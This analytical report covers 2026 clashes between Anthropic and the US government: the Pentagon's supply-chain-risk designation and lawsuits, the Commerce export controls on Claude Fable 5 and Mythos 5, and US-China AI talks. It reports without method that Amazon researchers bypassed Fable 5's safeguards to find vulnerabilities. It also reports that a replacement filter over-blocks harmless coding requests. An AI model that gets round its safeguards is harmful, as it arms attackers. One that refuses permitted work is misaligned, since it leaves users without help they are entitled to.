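More than 100 worried business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It therefore had much more to lose from the penalties than from losing the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average.

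Some investors raised similar concerns, but others kept buying. In February a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. By September its reported valuation was above $900 billion. In November its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day of public trading. They fell the next morning, when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

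These figures do not show that investors approved of Anthropic's usage limits, or that the government's full restrictions would have been harmless. Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's later growth because she had blocked most of the government's measures on 26 March. A few investors openly supported the company's position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation among those that joined a brief on its side.

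Briefs supporting Anthropic also came from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. They show support well beyond the technology industry, but they don't measure public opinion.

### Who stood behind the Pentagon's negotiator

Michael needed approval from Hegseth and Trump, who had both taken strong public positions. Hegseth's January order required the clause that Anthropic would not accept. After 27 February, any deal would also have contradicted Trump's statement that the government would not do business with the company again.

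Congress had much less influence. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not explain this. Lin's order mentions no request from Congress for more information.

Government users of Anthropic's models seem to have valued them. CNBC reported that the military used them in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. Contractors also had reasons to want a settlement, and their trade associations complained of cancelled contracts and unclear rules. But there is no sign that Hegseth needed either group's consent.

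### What rivals offered

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on the night Hegseth announced the designation, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*. Google and xAI also had military contracts, and Biddle (2026) obtained records of them for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

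OpenAI's published terms resemble those Anthropic wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibited using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

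OpenAI published this description more than four months after signing, so it may not match what the Pentagon accepted in February. The description also leaves open who decides whether a particular use breaks the limits. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in his message to staff, but OpenAI had just won the business his company had lost. If the limits were as firm as OpenAI suggests, the Pentagon cannot have objected to Anthropic over the limits alone.

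The Pentagon may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent by publicly giving way to a supplier. Suppose Claude with the two limits was worth 90 to the Pentagon, and a rival's model was worth 65, which is 80 minus 15 for the trouble of switching. The Pentagon would do better to accept the limits. But if accepting encouraged other suppliers to demand limits of their own, and this reduced the value of accepting by 30, to 60, the Pentagon would switch. It would accept even at 60 if there were no rival to switch to, so the refusal in this example depends on both the precedent and the rival.

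Anthropic's rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Claude, but it could not replace the model immediately. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way. Claude was probably hard to replace on classified networks because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models there.

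### Two laws and two results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for the conduct | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
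| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Finding on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The government acted because of a contract dispute |

Lin ruled that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found little evidence that Anthropic posed a danger. The government relied on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation and while Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo, Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government eventually dropped the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly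 tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests every new model before using it.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had punished it for criticising official policy. Her ruling covered Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252.

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under section 4713. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this could count as manipulating the product even without a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model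 through updates and on past refusals that the company had since resolved.

This part of the ruling is consistent with Lin's. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions and did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority held that whether section 4713 applies depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its reasons.

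Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because the phrase follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

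The consequences of the majority's reading support her. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the government could now designate a software company just because it can cut off customers who do not pay. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713 and "adversary" in the older law, which suggests that it wanted the newer law to apply more broadly.

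The judges disagreed more directly about free speech. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing Pentagon business. He noted that officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on military AI, and acted only after Amodei refused their terms. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years, and that Michael repeatedly complained in his memo about Anthropic's statements to the press.

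Amodei's statement on 26 February both rejected the contract and criticised the government, so timing cannot show which of the two prompted the government's response. The breadth of that response is more useful evidence. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Trump extended the ban to agencies with no military role or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion that his court reviewed.

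After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the rest of the government could still use the model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to almost every government contractor.

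On 18 November the administration opposed the rehearing request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

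### Whether going public helped Anthropic

By the evening of 27 February, both sides had publicly committed to incompatible positions, which is the danger described in Leventoğlu and Tarar's model of public promises. Amodei had said Anthropic could not accept the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth had said his position would never waver and his decision was final.

Even so, the negotiators kept talking. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". He had largely restored Anthropic's wording on bulk data collection and wanted only one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" the law with "in accordance with" the law. This could have mattered in practice, because the original phrase seems to require legal permission for each use, while the replacement might allow anything the law does not forbid.

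The email is good evidence that Amodei's public refusal had not ruled out an agreement. Michael also wrote that the Pentagon had made "significant concessions", so holding out may have won Anthropic better terms. But it is unclear whether Hegseth and Trump would have approved them. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public.

Minutes after Michael sent the email, The Information published a message to staff in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their deal. Amodei had written it for his employees, but it made a compromise harder for officials to defend and may have ended the last chance of reaching one. The message cannot have caused the formal designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before.

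Two-level bargaining explains the Pentagon's behaviour better than Anthropic's. Michael seems to have been ready to accept wording that his superiors had publicly ruled out. Amodei appears to have been defending his own position and the company's founding principles. Nothing suggests that his board or staff would have stopped him from conceding, and nervous customers gave him reasons to concede. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic could afford to lose the contract and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's rivals.

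Going public may have made the failure of the talks more damaging to Anthropic. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the talks could have ended quietly. If Lin is right, the government imposed its broader penalties because the company spoke out. In the D.C. Circuit's view, however, a private refusal could have led to the same exclusion from military work.

Anthropic continued to cooperate with the rest of the administration despite the dispute. On 3 December, White House officials met the company and other signatories of the government's AI accord to discuss safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Two weeks earlier, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

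## The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic responded by shutting down both models worldwide. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced AI. The department withdrew them after 18 days. Only ten days before the controls, President Trump had created a voluntary system for reviewing new models, so other developers now had to consider what might happen if they refused a government request.

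### The order of 2 June

American developers were already letting the government test unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May all five leading American developers had voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute.

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave intelligence officials a larger role. It directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The government would have access to such a model for up to 30 days before it went to "trusted partners", which developers would help the government choose. Under Section 3(c), nothing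 in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

Officials had until 1 August to design the system. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the system existed. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

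### From Amazon's warning to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

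Amazon was one of Anthropic's main investors and supplied it with computing power, so it was among the company's constituents. Constituents usually pressure their own negotiator, but Amazon apparently strengthened the other side. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

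Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals in the United States, such as a Canadian student in Boston. Even a check that caught 99 per cent of 100 million foreign users would have let a million through. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running.

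In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers a reason to complain to their government, but the difficulty of checking nationality is enough to explain the shutdown.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and he extended this access to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

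### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country. They also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners in the United States. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

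The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick said the risk he wanted to prevent was the models reaching such services.

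Neither ground clearly covers ordinary use of a model over the internet. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export control bureau said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

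The department could reply that access lets rivals copy a model by training their own on large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model a controlled release.

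Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible. He suggests that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted both models entirely, including their answers about cooking or tax. He also restricted users in allied countries, which the regulation on military intelligence does not target.

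R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The shutdown suggests otherwise for models that run on a developer's servers, because Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours. But the government had ordered it to cut off only foreigners, which it could not do.

### The government's account and Anthropic's reply

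David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports that White House officials described the controls as a last resort. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official says that the company's response had damaged the government's trust in it.

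Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company doubted that any developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a new one.

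Both accounts may be accurate, since Amodei could have refused because he thought the finding trivial. The main disagreement is over how dangerous the bypass was, and the later evidence mostly supports Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models reproduced the results, and that CAISI's researchers found both the original and the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion is more credible because it belongs to the department that imposed the ban, although Anthropic is the source for that opinion.

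The government still had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from weaker models. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might have led to a larger one. Officials had only hours to judge that risk.

Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Lutnick could therefore act quickly, but nobody outside his department had to test the evidence first. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) describes the controls as a blunt instrument used in haste, partly because of personal friction. One source familiar with the administration's thinking said a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough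 to settle the matter. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security specialists feared developers would remove abilities that defenders use to find flaws. This partly happened when Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

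### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes from Reuters, lists three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks in the two models proactively
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

In its announcement, Anthropic promised government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to warn the partners quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards.

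Much of this extended existing cooperation, since Anthropic had already worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release, but the threat attached to it was new. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

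The two sides' bargaining positions are enough to explain the terms, without a two-level explanation. Lutnick could impose the ban without a vote, and Anthropic was losing sales of its newest models while preparing to go public. Almost any company in that position would have settled. The government had a reason to settle too, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes.

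### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. It began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the ban, and shared the chosen partners' names with the government. Altman told users this was "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Request to limit the release |
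| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| First users allowed | More than 100 American companies and agencies, for Mythos 5 only | A small group of trusted partners |
| General release | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown | 9 July, 13 days after the limited release |

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the ban on Anthropic's models made the voluntary system voluntary in name only. OpenAI could see what had happened to a rival that refused. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales and a shutdown would cost $2 billion. The developer does better by accepting the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5 per cent risk of a shutdown.

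Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this argument. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Section 3(c) gives developers little protection against this. It states that the order itself creates no licensing power, but does not stop the Commerce Department from using its export powers.

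But the government punished Anthropic for refusing to withdraw a model already on sale, not for refusing to join the system, which did not yet exist. And OpenAI might have accepted a 13-day delay without any threat, to stay on good terms with officials. By July, cooperation was still voluntary in law, and perhaps in practice for models with modest hacking abilities, but it had become close to a requirement for the most capable ones.

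### Foreign users and allied governments

Lutnick's ban applied equally to allies and adversaries. Under the definition that Harvard Law Review describes, it covered foreign organisations as well as individuals. It therefore seems to have covered Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Foreign security teams also had to wait longer than American ones for Mythos 5. After 26 June, an American bank on the government's list could let its Indian engineers use the model, but a bank in India could not. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Some Indian organisations had been waiting for access since before the ban. The Indian Express reported in June that Anthropic had discussed giving a handful of them an earlier model, Mythos Preview,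 but had not yet done so.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the ban, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, but it had been negotiating with Anthropic since mid-June, so the lawsuit was probably not the main reason.

Allied leaders could have objected in person when Trump met them at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, five days into the shutdown. Lutnick did not mention their views in his published reasons for lifting the controls. He cited Anthropic's commitments and, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The first exemption also went to American organisations. If allied pressure had driven the decision, allied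 governments or companies would probably have been among the first to regain access.

The shutdown gave foreign governments and companies a strong reason not to depend on a single American supplier. Spencer Fane advised customers to require suppliers to show that they could switch to another model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that reproduced Amazon's results in Anthropic's tests. A foreign customer could therefore have used it for that work, but Mythos 5 would have been much harder to replace.

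### Release arrangements since August

The White House presented its voluntary framework to developers on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies at the meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the framework, but that the administration would not publish it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or which trusted partners get early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still secret on 10 September, and it remained so on 13 October.

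There is some reason to keep detailed tests of hacking abilities secret, because publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify, because a small developer that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, and may have to delay a launch while it finds out. Companies that know the rules can plan for them, and those chosen as trusted partners can start using a powerful model before their competitors.

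Developers now deal with several overlapping arrangements. They have testing agreements with CAISI, and the framework adds a review for covered models. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, before the White House presented the framework. Anthropic also has its commitments to Lutnick. The Commerce Department has not given up its claim that it can restrict access to a model by letter, so a developer that disagrees with a review still risks a shutdown.

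Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose the kind of early access it had to Fable 5, and allied governments would have to rely on classified American tests or wait for a model's release to run their own. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that developers outside the United States may face objections from their own governments if they hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

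## American and Chinese talks on AI, 2025–2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments share some fears about the technology but are competing to lead in it, and the United States limits sales of the best AI chips to China. By early December the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had said publicly what counts as an incident.

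### What the two governments say they agreed

Xi had already accepted one limit on military AI in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng a warning system for AI incidents, VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports.

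The two governments' written accounts of what the September visit produced nearly match. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" as the seventh outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost the same words from the White House. But the two sides disagreed about what to call the technology. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

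The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not mention military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference but gave no details (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

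| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange "by" November 2026 | Next exchange "in" November 2026 | Both governments' written summaries |
| Incident channel | Both sides will establish one | Both sides will establish one | Both governments' written summaries |
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part | AI in general must stay under human control | American version only in Bessent's interview |
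| Safety rules | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination | American version only in Trump's spoken remarks |

Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may have been rejecting a global regulator while remaining open to rules that the two countries chose themselves.

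### American constituents

Trump could start a dialogue without a vote in Congress, but he would need help from other Americans to achieve much through it, and some of them could make concessions to China politically damaging.

Chip sellers wanted access to Chinese customers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, attended the May and September summits.

Frontier developers have mixed interests. Chip controls hold back their Chinese rivals, but a warning system could oblige the developers to report embarrassing failures. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that technology executives attended the September state banquet. Their attendance shows that they had access to Trump, but not what they asked him for. Dario Amodei had argued that month for agreements with authoritarian governments where democracies could verify compliance.

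Security officials were suspicious of China before the talks began. Ahead of the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties pressed Trump to confront Xi over reports that China had given Iran intelligence for attacks on American troops. Although that dispute did not concern AI, it made any concession to Beijing harder to defend.

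Other legislators wanted much more than the leaders had agreed to. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI. The bills would give legal force to a promise like the one Bessent described.

The deal's critics objected for opposite reasons, as in Putnam's example of a divided side. People who want a pause would probably still prefer a weak warning system to none, so they have little reason to help opponents of concessions block one. Pause supporters would be more likely to join those opponents if Trump offered China better chips in return for vague promises.

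### Chinese constituents

The Communist Party leadership has the final say in China. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing faced economic problems at home and wanted to forestall new American tariffs and export controls. Xi has also asked for AI safeguards for domestic reasons. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. An incident channel helps with warning and emergency response without delaying self-reliance in chips.

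China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Its spokesman still called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has considerable power over developers, but its rules for generative AI were not designed for warning a foreign government about an escaped AI agent. Those rules, in force since August 2023, require companies offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

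Chinese companies have conflicting interests in chips. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a lot of computing power to train them. Domestic chip makers gain when those developers cannot buy from Nvidia. Local governments that subsidise data centres and AI companies might want cheap chips from any supplier or prefer to protect a local manufacturer. The armed forces have their own reason to resist limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries.

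There is very little evidence that any of these groups constrained Xi in the talks. The academics in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) repeat the official position, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) is similarly hopeful about cooperation. Chinese state media seldom report policy disputes, so their silence does not show that everyone agreed. An analyst can work out who would gain or lose from a deal, but this record does not show what Xi's officials told him they could not accept.

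### Chips as a side-payment or a threat

American officials have traded chip controls before. In July 2025 the administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Bessent described the restriction as a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. At a summit in South Korea that October, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers worldwide need. In return, the United States suspended a rule extending its technology controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Euro2day's Greek-language report *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

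Trump then allowed sales of a better Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence. That could have been a useful concession in negotiating an AI agreement, but by November 2026 Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Bessent said this was because China was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The low orders could also reflect official pressure to buy Chinese products.

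Suppose Beijing values an agreement on reporting incidents at 15 but values the secrecy it would lose at 20, so it refuses. If Washington adds chip licences worth 10 to Beijing, the agreement leaves Beijing with a net gain of 5, and it accepts. If Chinese manufacturers can supply most of the chips it needs, the licences may be worth only 3, and Beijing refuses again. Offering better chips might persuade it, but selling them would also reduce the United States' lead further.

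In November, three or four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule restricting remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

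BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was also the most prominent American official in the AI talks, so security officials may not have undercut the negotiators. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sees the unusual wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule. If so, Bessent was on the side that wanted tighter controls.

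China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi met Trump on the day it took effect. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". There is no sign that either government offered to change its position on AI safety in return for chips.

They could still make such a trade. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Trump and Xi also plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But relaxing the rule would be awkward for the administration at home. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes predictions that Congress will scrutinize its chip policy.

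### Whether Xi's freedom at home weakened him abroad

Xi faces no opposition party or contested election. If Putnam was right about entrenched dictatorships, Xi should get worse terms than a president who has to deal with Congress, courts and voters.

The May summit suggests the opposite. According to Japan Today's *Trump says Xi is 'all business' as talks resume after Taiwan warning*, American courts had limited Trump's power to impose tariffs, and price rises caused by the Iran war had made him vulnerable at home. He wanted results to show voters before the midterm elections. Trump said China had agreed to order 200 Boeing aircraft, though investors had expected about 500.

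The domestic constraints on Trump differed from the kind Schelling had in mind, so they hurt him in the talks. The courts took away one of his threats, and the coming election made it more politically damaging for him to end the talks without gaining anything.

It is harder to say who did better on AI. The United States got the incident channel that Bessent had proposed, but China also had reasons to want one. China did not get looser chip controls. Trump gave his own reason for not sharing American technology, though he could have said that Congress would never allow it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

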